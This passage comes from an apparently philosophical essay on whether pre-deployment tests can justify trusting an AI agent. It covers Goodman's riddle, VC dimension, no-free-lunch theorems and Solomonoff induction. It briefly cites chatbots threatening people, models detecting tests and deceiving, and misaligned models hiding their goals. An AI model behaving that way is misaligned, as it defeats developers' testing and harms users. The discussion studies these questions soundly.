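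He then concludes that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment at any time, no matter how much evidence people have collected.

The claim about the number of functions restates Goodman's riddle, and it is sound. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite number of weights, each stored to limited precision, can compute only finitely many functions. Arvan puts the number of adjustable values in ChatGPT at around 1.75 trillion. At 16 bits each, they would have 2 to the power of 28 trillion possible settings. No programme of testing could reduce that number much, so the fact that it is finite does not help the developer.

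The conclusion about probability does not follow, because the number of functions does not determine how probable each one is. Infinitely many functions cannot all have the same positive probability, since the total would exceed 1. Some must be more probable than others, so a very large number of misaligned functions can have a very small total probability.

Suppose a developer gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that its model will always behave well. The developer divides the other 0.5 among functions that begin to misbehave on a particular day, with 0.25 for the first day, 0.125 for the second, and half the previous day's probability for each day after that. After ten days of good behaviour, infinitely many misaligned functions still fit the record. But their combined prior was only about 0.0005, so the probability that the model will always behave well has risen to about 0.999.

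Other ways of dividing the 0.5 among the days eventually give the same result, though they may take much longer. The shares have to add up to 0.5, so the total for the remaining days must shrink towards zero.

Misaligned functions that do not depend on the date are harder to dismiss. If the developer had instead put all of the other 0.5 on "the model misbehaves once it controls critical infrastructure", ten years without such control would leave that probability at 0.5. Arvan is right that safety tests can only simulate this condition. But the 0.5 came from the developer's prior, and a developer who started at 0.01 would still be at 0.01. To show that misalignment is vastly more probable, Arvan needs a reason for giving functions like this one most of the prior probability.

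Counting every function equally, which may look neutral, would make all evidence worthless, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. An agent that had deleted a database in all 3,000 tests would then be no more likely to delete the next one than an agent that had never done so. Arvan does not reason this way himself. His article opens with chatbots that threatened people, including Microsoft's Sydney and Google's Gemini, and these cases are a reason to expect more trouble only if past behaviour is some guide to future behaviour.

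Under Laplace's uniform prior, the probability of permanent good behaviour is zero. If one lapse is enough to make a model misaligned, a developer who uses this prior must agree that misalignment is certain. But the same prior makes harm on the next familiar task very unlikely after 3,000 clean tests. Arvan's conclusion would in that case defeat claim C without showing that failures will be frequent or soon.

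### People and aircraft

If counting the functions that fit a language model's record were enough to rule out trusting it, the same argument would rule out trusting people and aircraft. A pilot's perfect record fits "flies safely until the first flight of 2030", and an airliner's record fits wings that hold only until tomorrow. We trust them because engineers know a good deal about how metal fails and airlines have seen many pilots cope with emergencies. That evidence is also finite, so someone could construct a grue-like predicate that fits all of it.

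Arvan thinks that people behave acceptably because police forces, armies and social practices reward good behaviour and deter bad, and that AI will need the same treatment. But we can rely on deterrence only by induction. A record of obeying the law under threat of punishment fits both "responds to deterrence" and "responds to deterrence until strong enough to ignore it". If Arvan can reasonably set the second description aside for people, he cannot reject safety tests merely because rival descriptions exist.

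There may still be good reasons to trust language models less than pilots. Arvan says that models can detect when people are testing them, that they sometimes deceive, and that hiding is the best strategy for a model with misaligned goals. Evidence for the first two claims would justify giving more weight to functions that misbehave only outside tests. This would be an ordinary empirical argument whose strength would depend on what researchers find in actual models. The third claim is about what a model would do if it had misaligned goals, so it makes a clean record less reassuring to someone who already suspects the model, but it does not make such goals likely.

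### Features that people cannot recognise

Quine trusted our sense of similarity because evolution had tested it. Neural networks have a different history and may sort things in ways that people do not. Buckner discusses evidence of this from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. In one case, researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, and a network labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another, a face-recognition network mistook a man wearing specially patterned glasses for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

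Researchers generally thought that networks made these mistakes because they had learned random quirks of their training data. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged this in 2019. They trained networks only on adversarial images, and these networks classified ordinary new photographs well. They also trained networks on images stripped of the features that people cannot recognise. These networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The unrecognisable features must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture. This would also explain why an image designed to fool one network often fools others, even into giving the same wrong label. According to Buckner, research groups that were initially sceptical replicated and extended the results.

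In Goodman's terms, the networks project predicates we have no words for, and many of their predictions come true. Buckner does not conclude that these predicates describe the world better than ours. Some may be artifacts, by-products of how a network processes its input. An artifact can be useful for prediction, as a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is coming from, but the flare is not an object in the scene. Other features may be real but invisible to us. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird with one may see striking patterns in plumage that looks plain to most people. Buckner thinks that we cannot yet tell which features are which, and that the answer may depend on what we want to use them for.

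To predict what the agent will do, the developer needs the predicates the agent responds to, whether or not they would be useful to a scientist. The developer called some tasks "familiar" and others "new" because of how they look to people, but the agent may group them differently. It might handle the new tool exactly as it handled an old one, or react to some detail of a new task that no engineer would notice. This doesn't affect claim A, but it weakens claim B, which the developer believes mainly because the new tasks seem similar to the old ones.

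Buckner suggests two checks that a developer could adapt. Scientists can compare networks with different designs, because a feature that all of them detect is less likely to be an artifact of any one design. This is only weak reassurance about safety, since some adversarial images fool several networks at once, which shows that different designs can share a weakness. Scientists can also change a feature and see what effect that has. A developer who suspected that the agent spared customers' databases only when their names contained the word "live" could rename the databases and rerun the tests. But someone has to think of the feature first, which is difficult if people cannot recognise it.

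## Statistical learning theory, from 1971

Goodman's riddle leaves a learner with countless generalisations that fit the same data. In statistical learning theory, the learner commits to a set of candidate rules before seeing any data, and mathematicians work out how many examples it takes to pick a good rule from that set. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed this approach in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and published their central paper in 1971. Leslie Valiant began a second line of work in 1984 with *A theory of the learnable*, in which he also asked whether a computer could learn in a reasonable time. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) explains the combined theory that grew out of both.

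### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose the developer in the worked case also wants a filter that labels each action its agent proposes as harmful or harmless, and has a set of examples that people have labelled correctly. A hypothesis, h, is any rule that gives every possible action one of the two labels. Its risk, R(h), is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same distribution as the examples. The developer can't calculate the risk directly without knowing that distribution, but can measure the rule's empirical risk, R̂(h), which is the proportion of the examples it mislabels.

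Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk from a given hypothesis class. It can fail badly if the class is too large. A class that contains every possible rule includes one that labels each example correctly and every other action harmless. That rule has an empirical risk of zero, but its labels for new actions are not based on the examples.

If we fix one rule in advance, its empirical risk will get close to its risk as examples accumulate, by the law of large numbers. But if we pick a rule because it did well on the examples, it may have done well only by chance. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets ten heads, even though none of the coins is biased.

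Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore looked for classes in which it is unlikely that any rule will do much better on the examples than on new cases. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for any margin ε and any small probability δ, there is a number of examples large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's empirical risk is within ε of its risk. The same number must work for every distribution.

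In such a class, empirical risk minimisation works. Let ĥ be the rule it chooses and h* the rule with the lowest risk in the class. The risk of ĥ is at most ε above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of h*, which is at most ε above the risk of h*. So:

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε

This compares ĥ only with the best rule in the class, which may itself be poor. A larger class is more likely to contain a good rule, but finding one takes more examples. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no class suits every problem.

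### Counting hypotheses

For a finite class, a short calculation gives the number of examples. Suppose that some rule in the class makes no errors at all, so that the learner can always find one that fits every example. A rule whose risk is above ε has a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting n independent examples, and this is less than e^(−εn). If the class contains |H| rules, the probability that any such bad rule fits all the examples is less than |H| × e^(−εn). To keep that below δ, it is enough to have:

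n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Suppose the filter's possible rules are all the programs that fit in 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or about 10³⁰. To be 95% confident that the chosen rule has a risk of at most 1%, the developer needs (69.3 + 3.0) ÷ 0.01, or about 7,200 examples. The number is so small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples.

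If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner has to compare error rates, which takes many more examples. *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* (Kino Zhao, 2018) gives the bound for this case, using an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. The probability that at least one rule's empirical risk differs from its risk by ε or more is at most 2|H| × e^(−2ε²n). For the same 2¹⁰⁰ rules, a 1% margin with 95% confidence requires about 365,000 examples.

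### Shattering and VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite, so counting their rules gives no bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a finite set of cases. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every possible labelling of them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

Suppose each action has a danger score, and each rule labels an action harmful if its score reaches the rule's threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, and a single action can get either label depending on the threshold. But no threshold labels the lower-scoring of two actions harmful and the higher-scoring one harmless, so the VC dimension is 1. Given ten actions with different scores, the thresholds can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

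Now suppose each action has two scores, so it is a point in a plane. Each rule classifies everything on one side of a straight line as harmful. If three points form a triangle, lines can label them in all eight ways. But lines cannot shatter any set of four points, so the VC dimension is 3. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle that the others form, no line separates it from all three.

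The VC dimension can be much larger than the number of adjustable parameters, as a class of sine waves with one parameter shows. Each rule labels the point x harmful if sin(αx) is negative, where the parameter α can be any number. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If α is 101π, only 0.01 is harmful, and if α is 11π, only 0.1 is. Other multiples of π give the remaining six labellings. The same method works for any number of points spaced in this way, so the class has infinite VC dimension. Some wave fits these points whatever their labels are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the wave will label the next point correctly.

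Let m(2n) be the largest number of different labellings that a class can give to any 2n cases. In the form that Zhao states, the VC bound guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((8/n) × ln(4m(2n)/δ))

If the VC dimension is a finite number d, m(2n) grows no faster than the dth power of n, and the margin shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. If the VC dimension is infinite, m(2n) is 2²ⁿ and the margin stays above 3, which is useless as a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The central theorem of the subject is that a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

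The bound can be loose even when the VC dimension is finite. For straight lines in a plane and 3,000 examples, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.28, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about four million examples. For large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to rule anything out.

### Testing a finished agent

These bounds have to cover every rule in a class because the learner uses the examples to choose one. When the developer tests the finished agent on tasks that played no part in training, there is only one hypothesis, so the bound doesn't have to allow for selection. Sterkenburg's 2025 sequel, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization*, points out that a fairly tight bound is then available without using VC dimension. This bound holds equally for an agent with a trillion weights and for a simple threshold.

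If we count each harmful act as an error, the agent's risk is its failure rate, p. An agent with failure rate p passes 3,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.000998

The bound is about 0.1%. Statisticians approximate it with the rule of three, which gives 3/n after n trials without a failure. The rule works because ln 20 is about 3. One failure in the 3,000 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

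Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound. For one hypothesis and errors in one direction, it is √(ln 20 ÷ 6,000), or about 2.2%. The bound is looser because it allows for as much sampling variation as there would be if the agent failed half the time, even though results vary much less when failures are rare. Over nine million familiar tasks, a rate of 2.2% would mean about 200,000 harmful acts, compared with about 9,000 at the exact bound. Both bounds are valid, so the developer should use the exact one, which is tighter.

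Selection is again a problem if the developer tests several agents and releases one that passes. The argument for finite classes then applies, and with 20 candidates the bound doubles to about 0.2%.

"95% confidence" describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, judged before anyone has seen the results. Like a severity of 0.95, it is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the claim is true. Imagine 1,000 developers whose agents all fail on one task in 500. Each runs 3,000 tests and calculates the exact 95% upper bound. About 983 of them will get a bound above the true rate, which is more than the 950 that 95% confidence requires. But two or three will see no failures, and all of them will be wrong, because their bound will be 0.1%, half the true rate.

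Sterkenburg describes two ways of getting from such a guarantee to a conclusion about a particular case. R. A. Fisher would reason that either the failure rate is below 0.1% or something improbable has happened, and would dismiss the second possibility. Jerzy Neyman would adopt a policy of acting on such bounds because the policy would be wrong at most 5% of the time in the long run. Neither approach gives a probability that this particular agent is safe, which would require a prior. Laplace's uniform prior gives almost the same figure, so misreading the guarantee as such a probability can seem harmless.

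### Popper's dimension

Shattering is closely related to Popper's idea of falsifiability. If a class can shatter a set of cases, no labels for those cases could refute the claim that one of the class's rules is correct. Popper measured a theory's simplicity by how much data it would take to refute it. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) call this measure the "Popper dimension" and compare it with VC dimension.

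*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (Dale, 2022) defines the Popper dimension, before any data come in, as the size of the smallest set of cases that the class cannot shatter, and the VC dimension as the size of the largest set that it can. Dale shows how much the two can differ with a class of rules that label every even number 0 but may label odd numbers in any way. A single even number with the label 1 would refute the class, so its Popper dimension is 1. Its VC dimension is infinite, because no labels for the odd numbers could refute it.

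The hypothesis that the agent never does harm on familiar tasks but may do anything on new ones has the same structure. It is easy to refute in Popper's sense, since one harmful act on a familiar task would refute it. But it is compatible with any results on new tasks, so a developer who accepts it still cannot predict what the agent will do on them.

David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik compared the two dimensions in 2009 and, according to Sterkenburg, argued that VC dimension is the better measure of falsifiability. Popper had claimed that his measure corresponded to the number of adjustable parameters, which the sine waves show to be a poor guide. A finite Popper dimension is useful to scientists who can choose which cases to examine, because they can choose ones that might refute the theory. Scientists who have to take whatever cases turn up need a finite VC dimension to be sure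 that any large enough set could refute it.

### Does the theory answer Hume?

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni of Princeton argued in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that the theory answers one version of the problem of induction, the question of how likely a method is to reach correct conclusions. If the class of rules has finite VC dimension and there are enough data, empirical risk minimisation, which they call enumerative induction, will probably choose a rule whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. Some philosophers hold instead that we justify our methods of inference by adjusting them and our beliefs until they fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. Harman and Kulkarni object that the results of this process are fragile and unreliable.

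They also consider classes with infinite VC dimension, such as the class of all polynomial curves, and discuss Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation for handling them. The learner arranges the rules in a sequence of ever larger classes, each with finite VC dimension, and chooses a rule by balancing its errors on the data against how late in the sequence it first appears.

The proofs assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data, which is a form of the Uniformity Principle, so they do not refute Hume. Harman and Kulkarni ask which methods are reliable if that assumption holds. Their critics doubted that the theory fully answers even this question.

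Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, objects that the theory justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce. He imagines a traveller about to board an aircraft who would like to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind its design. A philosopher who relies on learning theory can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth. Harman and Kulkarni reply, in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), that a learning method does provide one kind of evidential support, because the data and the features of a new case together support the label that the chosen rule gives it. This is reasonable, but they do not say how strong the support is, and a confidence level does not measure it. The traveller might be more reassured by tests of the finished aircraft, which correspond to the developer's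 3,000 tests.

In *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, Shafer (2009) doubts that the i.i.d. assumption holds in many applications. He traces the worry to 1703, when Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz that records of past deaths could reveal the probability that a young person would outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases appear, so no number of past deaths sets a limit on how things may change. Shafer adds that the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, and that researchers routinely shuffle them before applying methods that assume it. He also complains that the VC bounds need "cosmic sample sizes" to be informative. The four million examples needed for a straight line support this complaint.

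Harman and Kulkarni answer that the assumption is reasonable in some real cases, such as teaching a machine to read handwritten postcodes. They say the basic theory works well enough when conditions change slowly, and that parts of it extend to some processes in which cases are not independent. This helps little with the agent's million new tasks, which arrive all at once with a tool that no test included.

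Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, complain that the book claims only that structural risk minimisation is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible as the data grow without limit. Consistency is a weak property. Sterkenburg notes that even a learner that memorises its examples and gives every other case the same label can be consistent, if all possible cases can be listed. The objection applies to the book rather than the theory, because Vapnik himself defended the method with a bound that holds for a given number of examples.

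Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also distinguish accurate prediction from finding the truth. Even someone who knows the degree of the polynomial that generated the data may predict better with a lower degree if data are scarce. And a rule that predicts well may fail once people act on it. Nicotine stains on clothes could help predict lung cancer, but the prediction would fail if the government made everyone wash their clothes, because the policy would change the distribution. Releasing an agent can also change the distribution, because users who discover what it can do may start sending it requests that nobody sent to earlier products.

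If a method is reliable only when its class has a finite VC dimension, we need to know whether it does. Zhao proves that no general procedure can decide this for every class definable using addition and multiplication of whole numbers, even if the procedure can revise its answer any finite number of times. The question of when induction is reliable therefore becomes the question of when the VC dimension is finite. Zhao accepts that people can often answer this for a particular class, which is all a developer needs. The bound from testing a finished agent avoids the problem.

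Harman and Kulkarni's general answer is that they never meant the theory to cover all inductive reasoning. They chose it because it allows mathematical proofs about induction, and they say it would be lovely to have similar results for other cases. This claim is more modest than the one some of their critics attacked, and it withstands most of the objections.

### Occam's razor

Sterkenburg uses learning theory to defend a limited version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. He calls his defense a means-ends argument. Suppose someone wants a guarantee that learning will succeed relative to what they already assume about a problem. Such a guarantee exists only if their hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee and requires fewer examples. They therefore have a reason to express their assumptions in as simple a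 class as they can, whether or not the truth is simple.

Simplicity in this sense is a property of a class of rules, not of the individual rules in it. A class of two very complicated rules still has a VC dimension of at most 1. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0 and the best guarantee, but it leaves nothing to learn. People must therefore use what they know about the problem to decide how far to simplify the class, because the theory does not specify where to stop.

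People often do not know enough to justify a small class. Sterkenburg's sequel (preliminary version, October 2025) extends the argument to regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to each rule's error on the data. Structural risk minimisation is an example. Suppose a learner has 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. At 95% confidence, empirical risk minimisation on the largest class has an error margin proportional to √(100 + ln 20). With structural risk minimisation and equal weights for all the classes, the margin is proportional to √(d + ln 100 + ln 20), where d is the dimension of the smallest class that contains the best rule.

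The margin is about 44% smaller than with empirical risk minimisation if d is 25, and only about 2% larger if d is 100. Penalising complexity therefore helps a lot if a simple class contains a good rule, and does little harm if none does. In the second case the learner will probably notice, because the chosen rule will either make many errors on the data or come from late in the sequence.

The learner still has to choose the sequence of classes. Someone who put grue-like rules in the early classes would get guarantees of the same form, so the argument supports having some order of preference but does not show which order is right. Sterkenburg also leaves open how far the argument applies to deep learning, where huge networks often predict well without any explicit penalty.

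In 1987 Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner that finds short enough rules to fit its data will probably predict well, and they presented this as support for Occam's razor. Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that the proof depends on how few rules the learner considers, not on how short they are. Likewise, the figure of 7,200 examples for 2¹⁰⁰ rules would be the same for any other 2¹⁰⁰ rules chosen before the learner saw the data. Herrmann described an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex rules and, he argued, needs no more examples than one that considers the simplest.

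Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that such an algorithm is not well defined, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions and there may be no most complex one. They add that the learner's set has to contain the correct rule. A learner who starts with short rules can keep raising the length limit until the set includes the correct one, but a learner who starts from an arbitrary set needs some other reason to think the correct rule is in it.

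They nevertheless agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true, and they defend the preference for short rules as a practical way to search. How well this works depends on the language the learner writes the rules in, as in Goodman's riddle. At a risk of 1%, a correct rule 1,000 bits long would need about 70,000 examples, ten times as many as one 100 bits long.

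### What the i.i.d. assumption does

All these guarantees, for learning and for testing, depend on the i.i.d. assumption. Independence allows us to multiply probabilities, as in (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. If the 3,000 tests were so closely related that they counted as only 100 independent ones, the upper bound on p would be about 3% instead of 0.1%.

The theory connects tests to later use by assuming that both draw cases from the same distribution. Risk is the error rate on new cases from that distribution, so examples drawn from it are evidence about the risk. Learning theorists often stress that their bounds hold for *every* distribution. This means that the bounds hold whichever distribution supplies both the examples and the new cases, not that they still hold if the distribution changes between the two.

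Claim A is that the failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool. The developer drew tasks at random and used fresh sessions, so the assumption is reasonable and the bound of about 0.1% applies. Claim B is that the rate is low on tasks from a different distribution, and the tests give no bound for that. The agent could do harm on every one of the million new tasks, so the 3,000 results are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10.1% over the whole deployment, or just over a million harmful acts.

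Shafer points out that many prediction methods still work when the mix of cases changes, as long as the relation between a case's features and its label stays fairly stable. The agent's response to the new tool can be stable and still harmful, even though the agent may seem to meet this condition because its weights do not change after release.

These bounds cannot establish Claim C, that the agent will not fail in any situation, even on familiar tasks. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

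## The no-free-lunch theorems and the need for prior assumptions, from 1992

Statistical learning theory shows how to find a rule that is nearly the best in a hypothesis class, but gives no reason to think the best rule is any good. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer asked whether a learning method could do well without a lucky choice of class. Wolpert published his first results in 1992, and Schaffer followed in 1994 with what he called a conservation law for generalisation performance. They found that if every possible state of affairs counts equally, no method does better than guessing on cases it has not seen. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He credits the name "no-free-lunch theorems" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

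### A proof by counting

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* gives an example in which someone eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from earlier days whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. A learning algorithm here is any rule that turns the record so far into a prediction. There are seven possible records to predict from, including the empty one on the first morning, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

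The table compares two of them. Both predict tasty oatmeal on the first day. After that, "repeat" predicts the same as the day before and "reverse" predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors by "repeat" | Errors by "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the two algorithms makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. The same is true of the other 126, because each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. Suppose we know only which of an algorithm's predictions were right. Its first prediction is always the same, so we can work out what happened on day one. That determines its second prediction, so we can work out what happened on day two, and then day three in the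 same way. Averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm's error rate is one half, the same as for someone tossing a coin.

Wolpert and Schaffer worked with classification. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and a learner has seen the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions will be right in one of those four labelings, exactly one will be right in two, and neither will be right in the remaining one. Wolpert's full version allows partly random labels and averages over all possible label probabilities, with the same result.

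### How the theorems agree with learning theory

Practitioners often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, training each on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Wolpert held that this has no better formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that did worst. But learning theorists can prove that choosing the rule with the fewest errors works better than choosing the one with the most.

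Both results are correct. Learning theory guarantees only that the chosen rule will probably be close to the best in its class. If all possible labellings of a very large number of cases count equally, nearly all of them look like the results of coin tosses. On those labellings, every rule in a small class, even the best, is wrong about half the time, so it makes almost no difference which one a method finds.

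The learner would usually notice if the labels were coin tosses, because the chance that any of 2¹⁰⁰ rules fits 7,200 different examples is then at most 1 in 2⁷¹⁰⁰. Someone who weights all labellings equally and then finds a rule that fits must attribute the fit to a coincidence that unlikely, and must expect the rule to be wrong half the time on new examples.

The developer's bound of about 0.1% on the agent's failure rate still holds for the same reason. An agent that did harm on a random half of the tasks would have one chance in 2³⁰⁰⁰ of passing all 3,000 tests, so the developer would almost never calculate such a low bound for it. The bound relies on the tests being drawn at random from the pool, which provides a link between seen and unseen cases that the counting argument lacks.

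### The uniform weighting

The claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on giving every possible situation the same weight. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that this is the same as assuming the label of any new case is a fair coin toss, however many cases the learner has seen. They described it as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. Schurz adds that if we weight all endless sequences of successes and failures uniformly, with probability 1 the proportion of successes settles at one half and no computer program can generate the sequence. Someone who adopts the uniform weighting is therefore certain in advance that the world has no regularities to find, even though the weighting looks neutral.

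Wolpert anticipated this objection and replied that a different weighting could favour any algorithm, and that algorithms again perform equally well if we average over all the weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over weightings requires its own weighting, which needs justifying as much as the original did. They also question what the probabilities are. Wolpert seems to have meant physical chances rather than degrees of belief, but there is little reason to think that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution, let alone a uniform one.

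Wolpert argued that nobody can prove in advance that the world suits a favourite algorithm, not that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Several critics replied that the real world is regular. Wolpert did not deny this, but by making the claim the critics took on the burden of proving it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked him to justify the uniform weighting.

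### The result that survives

A weaker result, which needs no weighting of situations, is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the oatmeal example, every algorithm is wrong on all three days in exactly one history, and another algorithm that predicts that history is right on all three.

A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David includes a no-free-lunch theorem for random samples. If a sample is no larger than half the number of possible cases, then for every algorithm there is a distribution on which its expected risk is at least a quarter, while another algorithm makes no errors. Gordon Belot has proved similar results about predicting infinite sequences. In some of these settings, for every computable method, another succeeds in all the same cases and more. There is therefore no best computable method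 in those settings, but some methods are better than others, contrary to the claim that all are equivalent.

In computer science, a learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some functions to others that fit the data equally well. Every method that works from data alone has one, and a bias that helps in some situations does harm in others. The training method's bias affects what the agent does with the new tool, and the developer's own prior, a similar preference, affects what the developer expects the agent to do.

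### Local justification

In Norton's material theory of induction, facts about a subject justify an inference without any general rule. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth can infer the melting point of all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature. An inference of the same form about wax would be much weaker, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

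Sober's view that each induction needs its own assumption leads to a similar position. Okasha also denies that any general rule leads from data to conclusions. He accepts Bayesian updating but does not count it as such a rule, because its result also depends on a person's earlier opinions. Norton rejects even Bayesian updating as a general scheme.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this view to machine learning. The no-free-lunch theorems treat an algorithm as a function of data alone, but many standard algorithms also need another input. Empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class, and a Bayesian method needs a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this input a model (not to be confused with a trained AI model). They think we can ask whether empirical risk minimisation makes good use of the class we give it, but that it makes no sense to ask what the world must be like for the method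 to succeed in general.

The bounds of learning theory distinguish empirical risk minimisation from its opposite, a method that deliberately picks the rule with the most errors. The opposite method gets as close to the *highest* risk in the class of rules as empirical risk minimisation gets to the lowest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that empirical risk minimisation is justified relative to the class and its opposite is not. They give a similar defence of cross-validation. In a simple version, a developer trains 100 methods on half of 10,000 examples and picks the one that does best on the other half. The expected risk is then at most about 0.021 higher than if the developer had known from the start which method was best.

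The class or prior still needs justifying, which starts the regress that Sober accepted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the local view does not escape Hume's argument, but they note that the regress soon moves outside machine learning, because people did not reach most of these assumptions by running a learning algorithm. They think the theorems lead back to Hume's problem without deepening it.

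The regress helps the developer because each step produces a more specific claim that somebody can investigate, such as that the same training method usually produces similar agents. But doubts accumulate. A developer that is 90% sure of each of four assumptions, given the ones before it, can be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

The approach also fits neural networks less well than simpler methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that in deep learning it is hard to separate the method from the model, so there may be no clearly stated assumption to defend.

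### Solomonoff's universal prior

Another response is to look for one prior that suits every problem. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, and Leonid Levin later put it on a rigorous footing. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. The prior probability of some data x, written as a string of zeros and ones, is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so:

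M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter program. Short programs get the most weight, but every program in the sum gets some. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose for simplicity that the data are ten zeros and only two programs produce them. One is 10 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints ten zeros and then ones. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is also zero is 16/17, or about 0.94.

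Much of the case for this prior rests on an error bound. Suppose we measure a forecaster's loss in bits, so that it loses 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8. M is equivalent to a weighted mixture of the forecasts of all computable methods. If a method has weight w in the mixture, M gives any data at least w times the probability that the method gave. Taking logarithms:

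total loss of M ≤ total loss of the method + log₂(1/w)

For a method whose program is 1,000 bits long, the last term is about 1,000 bits however much data there is, or only 0.0001 bits per forecast over 10 million forecasts. If a computable process generates the data, M's forecasts will also, with probability 1, converge to the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, credit Solomonoff with combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence with Occam's preference for simple ones. They think he arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

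As with Schurz's bound, a small average loss can still include rare disasters. If M assigns a harmful act a probability of one in a million and the act happens, M loses about 20 bits. A limit of 1,000 bits on total loss would allow about 50 such acts.

### Why no computer can run it

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any forecasting method that a computer can run, another program can generate a sequence by running the method and always choosing the next bit to be the one the method rates less likely. The sequence is computable, yet the method never gives the correct bit more than an even chance. This is like the oatmeal history in which an algorithm is always wrong, except that a computer can produce this one.

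Putnam's argument does not apply to M because no computer can calculate it. Calculating it would require knowing which programs will eventually print the data, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print another bit. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that approximations of this ratio converge eventually but need not improve at every step. Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop at some point. If a computer could decide when to stop, the result would be a computable method, and Putnam's argument would apply to it.

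Sterkenburg also questions the assumption that a computable process generates the data. People can use only computable methods, but nature may not have the same restriction.

### The choice of language

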